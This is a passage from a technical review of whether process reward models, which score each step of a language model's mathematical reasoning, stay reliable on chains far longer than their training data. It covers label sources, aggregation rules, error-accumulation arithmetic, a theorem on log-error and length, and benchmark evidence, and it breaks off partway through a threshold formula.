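# Do process reward models stay reliable on reasoning chains longer than those they were trained on?

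## What is a process reward model, and what does it mean for one to stay reliable?

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that scores each step of a written chain of reasoning. Another language model, the solver, writes this reasoning as it works through a problem before answering. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the same text but gives the whole solution one score, and developers train it only on whether the final answer was right. Most research on both concerns mathematics, where a program can easily check final answers. Some researchers also hope that checking steps would help people oversee AI reasoning they could not check unaided.

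A step is whatever unit of text the process reward model scores. In most studies, that is a passage ending in a blank line. Chain length, written T, is the number of steps.

### One problem, scored both ways

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, print an example from a Hungarian national exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. What is the 13th term? The seventh term has to be 0, so the common difference d is −3 and the 13th term is −18. One attempt by the solver ended at −18. Another ended at −8, having gone wrong in its second step, which put the sum of the first six terms at 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. These are the scores for four steps of each attempt:

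| | Attempt ending at −18 | Attempt ending at −8 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, step by step | 0.99, 0.85, 0.85, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.53, 0.38, 0.38 |
| Lowest of these | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| ORM, whole solution | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The ORM prefers the wrong attempt. The PRM prefers the right one, and its score drops at the step with the bad sum.

That example was hand-picked, and the early comparisons were less one-sided. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two kinds of supervision did about equally well on grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more human labels and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and its PRM clearly outperformed the ORM. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the PRM picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority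 vote. These results made PRMs popular, but the results come from short solutions by a 2023 model.

### The training loss

Training a PRM is ordinary binary classification, repeated along the chain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the loss for one solution as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} -\big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

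Here p_t is the model's score for step t, given the problem and all steps up to and including t. The label z_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. T′ is the position of the first wrong step, or T if there is none. In the −8 attempt above, the first step has label 1 and score 0.99, which adds about 0.01 to the sum. The second has label 0 and score 0.53, which adds about 0.76. The remaining steps would not enter the sum.

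That cut is common, though not universal (the loss in *Math-Shepherd* runs over every step). For Lightman and colleagues, it limited the labelling work and kept the comparison with ORMs simple. There is also a conceptual reason. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out that once a chain contains an error, later steps inherit it, so there is no clear answer to whether those steps are "correct". They therefore label the prefix, meaning everything up to step t, because a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. On this view, the PRM is used for first-error detection, which means identifying the earliest wrong step or determining that there is none.

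Because of the cut, the PRM's training data has no examples of what comes after a mistake. This matters a good deal for solvers that go back and correct themselves, though hardly at all for tidy solutions.

### Where the step labels come from

The first large-scale step labels came from humans. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so only about 14% of the solutions reach the correct one.

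*Math-Shepherd* replaces human labellers with sampling. From each step, a model called the completer generates eight continuations, each ending in a final answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the soft label is the share that do. Wang and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions this way, 170,000 of them to grade-school problems from the dataset GSM8K and the rest to MATH problems. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a binary search to test fewer positions. They sample continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The number of positions they test then grows with the logarithm of the chain length. The label definitions have changed little since, and *Towards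 Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same two formulas.

The continuations estimate V, the chance that this completer reaches the right answer from this point, rather than whether the step is valid, so the label can be wrong in either direction. With eight continuations, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)⁸. If a step contains an error and one continuation in ten corrects it or cancels it by luck, the step is labeled "correct" 57% of the time. On a very hard problem, a valid step can be labeled "wrong". One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper asks for tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in simplified form, and their solver got it right in 0.1% of attempts. With a completer no better than that, a valid first step would be labeled "wrong" about 99% of the time.

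So the label depends on the completer and the problem as well as on the step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude that training on such labels makes a process reward model work partly like a value model, which predicts eventual success, when it should check whether each step is correct. The difference is tolerable on easy problems. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added continuations, which fits the formula because more continuations give a wrong step more chances to be labelled correct.

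The third source is a judging model, a large general-purpose language model that reads the solution and judges each step. Its labels address validity directly but include any mistakes it makes. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on picking the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for detecting the first error in a solution. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on chains that contain an error and accuracy on chains that do not.

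| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, mean F1 | Best of 8, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model (same 860,000 solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels, and the judge's labels gave better error detection. Human labels gave the best error detection with the smallest training dataset, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems and half the benchmark is harder than that. The four scores in the last column are nearly the same, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat them all.

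Labelling schemes also define errors differently. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a PRM with labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Those labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it undermines the solution. In one example from the *LeanPRM* paper, a true statement about divisibility is labelled "wrong" because the Lean translation named a library lemma in a form that Lean did not accept. The team suspects, but has not tested, that this difference in labelling explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench. A PRM can score lower because it is stricter than the benchmark's labels, and a longer chain has more places where that could happen.

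### From step scores to a decision

To compare whole solutions, someone has to turn T scores into one. This is aggregation, and the rules react differently when a chain gets longer:

| Rule | Score for the chain | Effect of one more good step, scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | Falls by 5% |
| Minimum | The lowest p_t | None, unless 0.95 is the new lowest |
| Mean | Average of all p_t | Moves slightly toward 0.95 |
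| Sum | Total of all p_t | Rises by 0.95 |
| Last | p_T only | Becomes 0.95 |

If training stops at the first error, p_t estimates the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were, so the product of these scores estimates the probability that the whole chain is right. Lightman and colleagues used the product and noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Their result with the minimum was almost as good, at 77.6% compared with 78.2% for the product. The sum has the opposite bias, toward longer chains. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which uses PRM scores to filter a solver's training data, found that the mean worked better than either the minimum or the sum, and attributes the sum's weaker result to this bias.

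Multiplying step scores makes little sense for a PRM trained on labels from continuations. Each score is already a forecast for the whole chain, so the product counts the same evidence many times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked best for these PRMs, and that the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The right rule therefore depends on what the scores mean, and using the wrong one in a test on long chains would make it hard to separate the rule's effect from the PRM's reliability.

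People put the scores to four main uses:

- **Best-of-N.** The solver writes N solutions and the highest-scoring one wins.
- **Step-by-step search.** The PRM scores partial solutions, and the solver continues only the best ones.
- **Reward in training.** The solver gets a reward at each step, not just at the end. Wang and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K like this, against 81.8% with an ORM as the reward.
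- **Error detection.** The PRM flags the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

Different uses of a process reward model require different things of its scores. Best-of-N selection only requires them to rank finished solutions to the same problem correctly. Error detection requires a given score to mean the same thing in every chain and at every step, whether step 3 or step 300. Search and training require accurate scores partway through a chain, before there is an answer to check.

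A PRM can also do well at best-of-N without checking steps much. For four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were working largely as ORMs when step scores were combined by taking their minimum or product. A good best-of-N result on long chains would therefore be weak evidence that the step scores remain reliable on those chains.

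### How long the chains are

The training chains were short. Luo and colleagues counted steps in both PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* and found that most solutions have fewer than 20. Wang and colleagues trained all their models with a maximum sequence length of 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Later datasets allowed moderately longer solutions. *SCOPE* (2025), a PRM training set built with a newer solver, limited each solution to 2,048 generated tokens. Some applications also had tight limits. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports PRM-guided search on GSM8K with at most 10 steps and 400 tokens.

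Current reasoning models write a long, exploratory thinking trace before a short, orderly final response. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports average output per problem on hard mathematics of between 54,000 and 68,000 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, depending on the model and difficulty level, and between 20,000 and 27,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Less demanding work produces less text. On the diagram problems in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemma 4 31B used roughly 11,000 to 17,000 tokens with thinking switched on, and gemini-3.8-flash used about 1,000 to 6,000 at its low-effort setting.

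60,000 tokens is more than 100 times a 512-token limit and about 30 times *SCOPE*'s limit. These counts are in tokens, so the number of steps is a guess. At 50 tokens a step, 60,000 tokens would make 1,200 steps, while most of the training solutions had under 20.

### Length, style and difficulty

A drop in a PRM's accuracy on such traces doesn't show that length is the cause, because at least three things have changed at once. The chain has more steps. The writing is different, with false starts, second thoughts and repeated checks where the training data had textbook derivations. The problems are also harder, and the solver is stronger, so its remaining mistakes are probably less obvious.

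Ordinary benchmark data mixes step position with difficulty. In the test set that accompanies *VisualPRM* (2025), a PRM for problems with images, most solutions have fewer than 15 steps. The share of wrong steps is low for the first three steps and then climbs. *VisualPRM* attributes this to difficulty rather than to position itself. Problems that need more steps tend to be harder, so the late steps come disproportionately from hard problems. A plot of a PRM's accuracy against step number on this data would also reflect difficulty.

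Output length does not always increase with difficulty. Among failed attempts in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average output fell from 79,100 tokens on the easiest level to 54,800 on the hardest, apparently because the model gave up on approaches sooner. Length is harder to separate from style. On the six harder diagram tasks in *Seeing vs. Counting*, switching on thinking made Gemma 4 31B write about six to eight times as much about the same images, and the text also became more exploratory.

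A PRM's reliability can depend on the style of a solution and the model that wrote it, even when length barely changes. Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their automatic labels was better at picking solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this partly to their dataset being four times larger, and partly to PRM800K consisting of GPT-4's solutions while the test solutions came from fine-tuned LLaMA models. They did not separate the two effects. An experiment that isolates length would have to add steps while keeping the problem, the solver and the writing style the same.

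### A reliable step score and a reliable chain score

A PRM can give a false alarm, marking a correct step as wrong, or miss an error, marking a wrong step as correct. It is reliable at the step level on longer chains if neither error rate rises with the step's position, other things being equal. It is reliable at the chain level if the final decision, whether a ranking or a verdict, does not get worse as chains get longer.

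A PRM's step scores can stay accurate while the decisions based on them get worse, and vice versa. Suppose a PRM rejects a chain if any step scores below a threshold. A correct chain of T steps then has T chances to be wrongly rejected, so longer correct chains can be rejected more often even if each score is as accurate as before. Conversely, if the scores on late steps drift down equally for all N candidates, they are wrong as probabilities, but best-of-N may still select the same candidate.

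Most published scores are for whole chains, not individual steps. ProcessBench gives credit for a flawed chain only if the model identifies the exact step where the error occurs, and for a sound chain only if the model accepts every step as correct. A lower F1 on longer chains could therefore mean that the PRM is worse at judging each step, or only that it had more steps to judge. To distinguish the two, we need false-alarm and miss rates at each step position.

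## How do small errors on single steps add up over a long chain?

Take the simplest case first. A PRM has the same false-alarm rate, a, at every step, its false alarms on different steps are independent, and it rejects a chain if it flags any step. It then accepts a flawless chain of T steps with probability

$$(1-a)^T$$

| Steps | Flawless chains accepted when a = 2% | Highest a that still accepts 90% |
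|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.105% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | 0.0105% |

The last column is roughly 0.105/T, so a chain ten times as long needs a false-alarm rate one-tenth the size.

A developer can reduce false alarms by lowering the score below which the PRM flags a step, but the PRM then misses more errors. The increase depends on how well the scores separate right steps from wrong ones. Suppose the scores for right and wrong steps follow normal distributions with equal spread and means three standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 2% of right steps then misses 17% of wrong ones. If the developer lowers the threshold so that 90% of flawless 100-step chains pass, the PRM misses 53% of wrong steps. Achieving the same pass rate on 1,000-step chains raises the share missed to 76%.

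First-error detection also becomes less reliable the later the error occurs. To locate a first error at step k, the PRM has to flag that step without having flagged any earlier one. With a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate b, the probability of this is (1 − a)^(k−1) × (1 − b). At 2% false alarms and 17% misses, that is 77% for an error at step 5 and 31% for an error at step 50.

Longer chains are also less likely to be entirely correct. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process that gets each step right 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, it gets 99 right on average, but it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time.

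Real error rates aren't constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, found that a PRM detected errors better than a value model in early steps but worse in later ones. A constant rate is still a useful baseline because it isolates the effect of chain length.

### What each aggregation rule does with the noise

Many applications combine the step scores instead of rejecting a chain at the first flag. We can compare the rules using a PRM with the same 2% false-alarm rate and only two possible scores. It gives a correct step 0.95, or 0.30 if it raises a false alarm. It always gives a wrong step 0.30, so it never misses an error.

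| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: flawless chains that score 0.30 | 18% | 87% | nearly all |
| Product: score with no step flagged | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Mean: drop caused by one wrong step | 0.064 | 0.0064 | 0.0006 |
| Mean: standard deviation among flawless chains | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The product's bias against extra steps becomes severe on chains this long. A 10-step chain with one wrong step and no false alarms scores 0.19, while a perfect 100-step chain scores only 0.006. The product also accumulates noise. Its logarithm is a sum over steps, and the standard deviation of that sum among correct chains grows from 0.5 at 10 steps to 1.6 at 100. One wrong step lowers the logarithm by about 1.1 on average, which is less than the ordinary variation between correct chains at 100 steps.

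The minimum falls too, because the lowest of 100 noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 10. The mean doesn't fall as the chain grows, and its noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the effect of a wrong step shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. With these numbers, the noise exceeds that effect from about 50 steps on, so the mean may not reveal a single fatal error. The geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, removes the product's length penalty but dilutes errors in the same way.

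The shrinkage affects best-of-N less if all the candidates are equally long, because each candidate's product then contains about the same number of factors below 1, so the shrinkage cancels when the scores are ranked. Zheng (2026) notes in *StrictPRMBench* that the product and the geometric mean rank equally long candidates identically. In the two-value example, the ordinary mean also gives the same ranking, because all three order the candidates by their number of flagged steps.

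Suppose the solver writes one flawless solution and one with a single wrong step, both of the same length. Counting a tie as half a win, the flawless one wins this often:

| Rule | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, geometric mean or mean | 92% | 69% | 56% |
| Minimum | 91% | 57% | 50% |

At 100 steps, a PRM that would accept only 13% of flawless chains can still pick the better of two candidates 69% of the time. Comparing candidates cancels only the length penalty, though. Random false alarms still differ between candidates, so the choice gets closer to chance as chains get longer. Using the minimum step score works worst here because it ignores how many steps the PRM flagged. It would work better if real errors scored lower than false alarms.

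Real candidates vary in length, and Zheng tested how this affects which one is selected. Each problem had 32 solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, replaced another candidate with the shortened copy, and compared the choices before and after. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two mathematics benchmarks, the choice changed more often when candidates were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points. When the replaced candidate had not been the winner, every change was a switch to the shortened copy.

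The effect on final answers was much smaller. With a PRM from the Qwen family, both rules chose a correct answer to 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On 500 competition problems, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369, even though the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of the problems. A length penalty can therefore change which reasoning a PRM rewards with little effect on answer accuracy.

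Other comparisons disagree about the best rule. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight advantage for the mean but keeps the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers problems with images, the geometric mean was best or nearly best at choosing among eight solutions. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found the minimum far better than either mean for judging validity. For judging redundancy, where the scores were probably noisier, the means did slightly better than the minimum. This fits the arithmetic above, since averaging helps when scores are noisy, while the minimum works better when they are accurate.

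Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule for combining step scores also depends on the labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern for the last step's score. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) reports that, with labels from sampled continuations, rules that emphasize high scores beat both the minimum and the product.

A compromise between the minimum and the mean can be close to "worst step" on short chains and close to a plain average on long ones, even when its settings stay fixed. Jia, Fang and colleagues train their PRM with a weighted average of the error probabilities it gives to successive prefixes, in which higher probabilities get more weight. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the worst prefix, and 0.2 worked best in one of their experiments. At that setting, if a chain's only error is in its last step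 and the PRM identifies it perfectly, the pooled error probability is 0.94 for 10 steps, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000.

### A theorem about error and length

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about how errors accumulate. They write x for the problem together with the whole chain, and f(x) for the true probability that the chain is correct. They write u_t for the true probability that step t is correct, given x and that all earlier steps are correct. They assume that a correct final step implies that all earlier steps are correct, which rules out recovery from errors. Under that assumption, f(x) is the product of all the u_t.

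The PRM's score for step t is û_t, and its score for the chain is the product of the û_t. The error is measured on a log scale:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t$$

Each δ_t has two parts. The first, m_t, is the average error at that step given x. The second, ξ_t, is the random remainder, which averages zero. There are three assumptions about the remainders, with constants σ² and γ that do not depend on T:

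- **Noise at every step.** The variance of ξ_t given x is at least σ².
- **Limited cancellation.** The covariances between the remainders at different steps, summed over all pairs, are at least −γT.
- **Noise outweighs cancellation.** σ² is greater than 2γ.

The result is a lower bound on the average squared log-error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

The proof uses the fact that the average squared error is at least the variance of the summed remainders. That variance is the sum of the individual variances, which is at least σ²T, plus twice the sum of the covariances, which is at least −2γT.

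If σ² is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical random error of about 10% in each score, and γ is 0, the average squared log-error at 100 steps is at least 1. A log-error of 1 means the product is off by a factor of 2.7. At 1,000 steps the lower bound is 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 24.

A generative PRM writes out its checks, and generating them by random sampling adds at least τ² more noise per step. With one sampled check, the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2γ)T.

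For an ORM, the log-error ε is the log of its single score minus log f(x). Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of ε given x is at most a constant, τ²_orm, whatever the length. They write β²_orm for the mean square of its systematic part and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \le \tau_{\mathrm{orm}}^2 + \beta_{\mathrm{orm}}^2$$

There is no T in this bound, and they conclude that ORMs are preferable for long chains.

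### How much the assumptions decide

The two bounds differ largely because of their assumptions, which make noise accumulate with every step for the PRM but cap the total noise in advance for the ORM. If we put the same cap on the PRM's noise, the same algebra would give it a bound of the same form, also with no T.

The ORM's other term, β²_orm, could also depend on length, since nothing in the proof keeps it constant. Suppose the true probability is 0.99 at every step and an ORM always outputs 0.5, so it has no random error. The true log-probability of the whole chain is about −1 at 100 steps and −10 at 1,000, while the ORM's log score stays at −0.7. The squared error therefore rises from about 0.1 to almost 90.

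Once γ reaches half of σ², the PRM bound is zero or negative and gives no information, because a squared error can't be negative. Suppose each step's random error is a fresh disturbance minus the disturbance from the step before. When the errors are summed, all but the first and last disturbances cancel, so the total no longer grows with T. A PRM that is too generous at one step and equally too harsh at the next would behave like this.

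The first assumption has a more basic problem. A trained discriminative PRM gives the same scores each time it reads the same chain. Since x includes the whole chain, fixing x also fixes the error at each step, and the variance of ξ_t is zero. The variance can be above zero only if there is another source of randomness, such as retraining the PRM on different data. The theorem would then be about the average over many training runs. For one fixed PRM, all of the error is in the systematic terms m_t, which might cancel or might all have the same sign. The assumption fits generative PRMs better, because sampling makes their scores random.

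The theorem also requires the product rule. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues instead use the minimum, following *VersaPRM* (2025), which introduced a PRM for many subjects. The log of a minimum isn't a sum over steps, so the proof doesn't apply. Log-error is also a poor guide to how well the minimum ranks chains. If every step has a true probability of 0.99 and the PRM scores every step perfectly, the minimum is 0.99 at any length, while the true probability for a 100-step chain is 0.37. The log-error grows with length, but two such chains of equal length still tie, as they should. The measured verdicts of their PRMs do get worse on longer chains, but the theorem doesn't establish why.

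Other theoretical work finds that learning from outcomes also gets harder as chains get longer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies step rewards learned from only the total reward of each chain. Its upper bound on the resulting error contains a factor of H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, and falls with the square root of the amount of data. Other things equal, keeping that guarantee for chains ten times as long takes a thousand times the data. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual needs may be lower. The paper's main conclusion is still favourable to outcome supervision, which needs more data than process supervision only by a polynomial factor in H if the training data cover the relevant steps well enough.

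Emadi reaches a harsher result under different assumptions. If later steps partly blur the difference between a good and a bad early step, the information about step t that remains in the final outcome shrinks at least as fast as η^(H−t), where η is below 1. In one worked example, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps within about 110 of the end when η is 0.9, but only within about 32 when η is 0.7. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a milder effect, with step labels reducing the number of training examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains.

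Emadi's limit makes the absence of T from the bound a weak reason to expect outcome models to be unaffected by length. But none of this proves that PRMs beat ORMs on long chains. The limit is about working out which early step was at fault, and an ORM can judge a whole chain without doing that.

### When errors are correlated

Step scores within a chain are unlikely to be independent. Jia, Fang and colleagues point out that each prefix contains all the earlier ones and that each step builds on what came before. If a PRM misreads a definition in step 4, it may well flag every later step that uses that definition.

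Clustering of this kind makes pass-or-fail verdicts less sensitive to length. Suppose the average false-alarm rate is still 2% per step, but one chain in five has a rate of 10% and the others have none. The PRM then accepts 87% of flawless chains at 10 steps and 80% at 100, compared with 82% and 13% when errors are independent. The average false-alarm rate alone therefore doesn't determine the acceptance rate. But if the 10% rate applies to every solution to certain problems, rather than to scattered solutions across all problems, the PRM will reject almost every 100-step solution to those problems, however many the solver writes.

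The same positive correlation makes the product less accurate. If the random errors on any two steps have correlation ρ, the variance of the log product is σ²T[1 + (T − 1)ρ]. With ρ = 0.1 and T = 100, the variance is about 11 times what it would be if the errors were independent. On very long chains, the variance grows as T², much faster than Lee and colleagues' lower bound.

Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. Emadi uses the standard result that averaging any number of repeated samples with pairwise correlation ρ reduces noise no more than averaging 1/ρ independent samples would. The same limit applies to step scores, so at a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 of them reduces noise no more than averaging 10 independent ones.

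In best-of-N, an error shared equally by all candidates doesn't change which one is chosen, but biases often depend on how a solution is written. *CoLD* (2025) deals with PRMs that over-reward wordy steps, partly by subtracting a penalty proportional to step length. Without a correction, these PRMs would inflate the score of every step from a consistently wordy solver. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, rated computation steps too low at every position, which would count against solutions that show more of their calculations.

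Such biases add up faster than random errors, but they are easier to correct. In *LUCID*, giving the judge feedback about its own biases improved its accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the biases with random mistakes, the same procedure raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

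## What do tests that vary the length of the chain show?

The calculations above use a fixed error rate per step, but that rate could change on longer chains. A clean test would train a PRM on chains up to some length and try it on longer ones, with equally hard problems and the same writing style. No published study seems to have done this with a full-size PRM. Existing studies either sort ready-made chains by length, which introduces differences in difficulty, or use small artificial tasks.

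### Four verifiers on 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues trained four verifiers from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One ORM and one PRM were discriminative, meaning that they output a score directly. The other ORM and PRM were generative and wrote out their checks before giving a score. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects, including law and engineering. A small Llama model wrote about 84,000 solutions for training and 249,000 for testing, and a larger Llama model labelled the steps.

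The researchers sorted the test solutions into eight groups, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162 steps, and measured how well each verifier predicted whether the final answer was right. Both PRMs lost considerably more accuracy on the longer solutions than the ORMs did.

Longer solutions also came from harder questions. A majority vote, which ignores the reasoning and only counts final answers, got much worse with length too. If the accuracy measure, F1, is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, it also falls when correct solutions become rarer, even if the verifier is as good as before. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has an F1 of 80% when half the solutions are correct, and 67% when a quarter are. A drop in one verifier's F1 on longer solutions is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that length made the verifier less reliable.

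The gap between PRMs and ORMs is better evidence, because all four verifiers judged the same solutions. But hard questions could hurt PRMs for reasons unrelated to length. The labelling model probably makes more mistakes on them, and only the PRMs learn from its labels. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K and found that the discriminative PRM was very sensitive to the noise. Some long chains also recover from an error, and a PRM that flags the error then misjudges the final answer.

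Lee and colleagues also computed the correlation, across the 14 subjects, between a subject's average number of steps and each verifier's gain over a majority vote. The table also gives each verifier's overall accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote.

| Verifier | Best of 16 | Correlation between chain length and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | +0.399 |
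| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | −0.058 |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | +0.316 |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | −0.608 |

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only fourteen subjects. A standard 95% interval around −0.608 runs from about −0.86 to −0.11, so the generative PRM probably did worse in subjects with long solutions. The interval around −0.058 runs from −0.57 to 0.49, which is compatible with anything from substantial harm to a moderate benefit. Overall, the discriminative PRM performed as well as the discriminative ORM.

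The discriminative PRM's training solutions were also about as long as its test solutions, so a general mismatch in length can't explain its extra losses on long chains. Those losses could come from accumulated step errors or noisy labels. This reasoning doesn't apply to the generative PRM.

### A training set that lost its long chains

Lee and colleagues trained their generative verifiers on written checks from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. It wrote four checks of each training solution, and they kept only those that agreed with the labels. For the generative ORM, a check had to match one label, and 51.1% passed. For the generative PRM, a check had to match the label on every step up to the first error, and only 28.0% passed.

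A filter like this removes a larger share of long chains than of short ones. If QwQ-32B agreed with the label on each step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a check of 5 correct steps would pass 59% of the time and a check of 20 correct steps 12% of the time. The researchers also discarded checks longer than 8,192 tokens, which may have removed more of the long chains.

They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here means sorting the training chains and the test chains by length and averaging the difference between chains at the same rank. The mismatch was 0.2 steps before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM. It varied by subject, from 0.6 steps in history to 6.9 in chemistry and 12.7 in engineering, where only 13.5% of the checks passed. The larger the mismatch in a subject, the less the generative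 PRM tended to gain over a majority vote, with a correlation of −0.625. The other three verifiers showed no such pattern, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.35.

This is close to a direct test of what happens when a PRM trains on shorter chains than it has to judge, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the mismatch to subjects at random. The four largest mismatches were in engineering, chemistry, physics and mathematics, which differ from history in much more than length. Subjects with long solutions also lose the most long chains, so the correlations of −0.608 and −0.625 may largely reflect the same pattern. Engineering is an outlier that could account for much of the correlation. The filter also left fewer training chains as well as shorter ones.

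Two follow-ups come closer to an experiment. In one, the researchers relaxed the filter to keep any check with the right overall verdict. In the other, they kept the strict filter but used Gemini 2.0 Flash to relabel the training steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels.

| Generative PRM's training data | Checks kept | Length mismatch | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 28.0% | 3.1 steps | 64.3% |
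| Relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.0 steps | 64.8% |
| New step labels | 44.0% | 3.3 steps | 64.8% |

The relaxed filter cut the length mismatch by a third and raised accuracy by about half a point. The new labels raised accuracy by the same amount but made the mismatch slightly worse, so if anything helped, it was probably the extra data. Even if the relaxed filter's whole gain came from reducing the mismatch, and the effect were linear, removing the mismatch completely would add only about 1.6 points, while the generative ORM was 5.8 points ahead.

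The relaxed filter let in checks with wrong verdicts on individual steps, which may have reduced the benefit of longer chains. So the length mismatch could still matter, but this study is weak evidence that it was the main problem.

### Traces of several thousand tokens

MMLU-Pro solutions are mostly short. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested verifiers on much longer text. They collected 1,236 thinking traces from the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 grouped each trace into sections, 16 on average, and human annotators with graduate training marked the sections that contained errors. In the resulting benchmark, DeltaBench, a verifier has to find all the wrong sections, not just the first.

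The researchers tested six open PRMs and 17 critics, which are general-purpose models prompted to list the sections that contain errors. The critics did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The PRMs' scores were low and stayed roughly the same as traces got longer. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2%, against 40.8% for the best critic, GPT-4 Turbo. Four of the six PRMs scored about 12% or less, so their scores had little room to fall on longer traces.

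He and colleagues suggest that PRMs are steadier because they score one section at a time, whereas a critic must process the whole trace at once. The result for critics is consistent with *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which reports that GPT-4o's error detection generally fell as responses got longer, and that it missed more errors in the middle of a response than at either end. A reward model that gives a whole response one score instead caught more errors near the end. Neither model is a PRM, but the comparison suggests that the effect of length depends on how a verifier processes the text.

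The flat PRM result also depends on how He and colleagues turned scores into verdicts. They doubted that a threshold chosen on ProcessBench would suit such different text, so they set a new one for each PRM:

$$t = \mu - \sigma$$

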